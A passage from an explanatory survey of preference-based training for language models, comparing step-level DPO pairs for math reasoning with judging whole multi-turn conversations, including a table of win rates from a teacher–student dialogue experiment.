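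To build about 10,000 such pairs, Lai and colleagues collected model solutions with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 located the first mistake in each. The model then generated several continuations from the last correct step to supply the correct alternative. Lai and colleagues found that the model's own steps worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by nearly 3% for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

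Part of the benefit of step pairs may come from the options sharing a beginning rather than from their being shorter. In the DPO loss, the probability of any opening that two answers share cancels out, so a pair of complete answers that diverge only at the mistake would also avoid penalizing the correct opening. Step pairs also include information that pairs of complete answers lack, because someone has already located the mistake. The two methods would therefore have different amounts of supervision even with equal numbers of pairs.

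Later work mostly automates the search for the mistake. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline, with labels from a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a solution. To label each step, at least eight completions are sampled from it and checked against the correct final answer. A six-step solution needs at least 48 completions, whereas labelling the solution as a whole takes one check of the final answer. The step labels are derived from final-answer correctness through additional computation, with no extra human judgement.

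The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also lists tree search and stronger language models as sources of step-level pairs. For agents, it describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on single steps of a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

Researchers also disagree about which steps to use. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on scores for every step instead of only the first mistake. *CPL* (2024) argues that first-mistake pairs explore too few lines of reasoning, and adds each step's estimated *advantage*, how much better the step is than the policy's average choice at that point. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues drop the comparisons and fit estimated step values directly.

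*GPO* (2025) proves that DPO on pairs of steps ranked by advantage has the same solution as a reinforcement learning objective that gives exponentially more weight to steps with a higher advantage. As in DFA's theorem, the judge has to consider a step's long-term effects. The paper's version of DPO, which concentrates on critical steps, scored 1.1 to 6.7 points higher than ordinary DPO on seven measures. The two largest gains were both from 20.00% to 26.67%, which would each be two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

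*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that step-aware training gives more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. The methods behind this conclusion include one that contrasts complete solutions and another that inserts artificial errors at chosen steps, so the conclusion doesn't isolate the effect of comparing steps.

### Conversations judged as a whole

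Whole-output comparisons did better in a teaching task from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays a teacher who explains a topic, and another plays a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, reads two complete conversations and picks the better one. Lang and colleagues argue that single turns are hard to judge because their value depends on what follows. For example, a chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering may look unhelpful until the user's reply makes a much better answer possible.

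They compare this with two kinds of turn-level training, both using two possible replies at the same point in a conversation. In one, the judge predicts which reply will be better for the conversation overall. In the other, both versions of the conversation continue to the end before the judge compares them. The table shows how often the teacher trained on whole conversations won. All rows use the same basic procedure of fitting a reward model to the answers and then training the teacher on it.

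| Final judge | Basis of the turn-level labels | Wins for whole-conversation training |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | Predicted effect of each reply | 60% |
| Flan-T5 XL | Completed conversations | 59% |
| Gemini Ultra, small teacher | Predicted effect of each reply | 55% |
| Gemini Ultra, larger teacher | Predicted effect of each reply | 82% |

The small teacher has 770 million parameters and the larger one has 3 billion. Lang and colleagues' algorithm, which compares conversations without assuming a hidden reward, won by more, with win rates of 72% and 95% against the same turn-level baseline. Those win rates reflect both the whole-conversation labels and the new algorithm.

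A larger number of labels per conversation is unlikely to explain the result, because a ten-turn conversation offers ten turn-level questions and only one about the whole. The first baseline was at a disadvantage because its judge had to guess how a conversation would develop, while the final test used completed conversations. The second baseline still did worse without this disadvantage.

Lang and colleagues suspect that turn-level labels go out of date. The value of a reply depends on how the teacher would continue, and the teacher changes during training. SPO and TailorPO limit this problem by generating and labelling new candidates throughout training, which is easy when a model is the judge. If people made the long-term judgements, they would have to keep labelling new candidates as the system improved. A preference between two finished conversations doesn't go out of date in this way,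 because it doesn't depend on what the teacher would do next.
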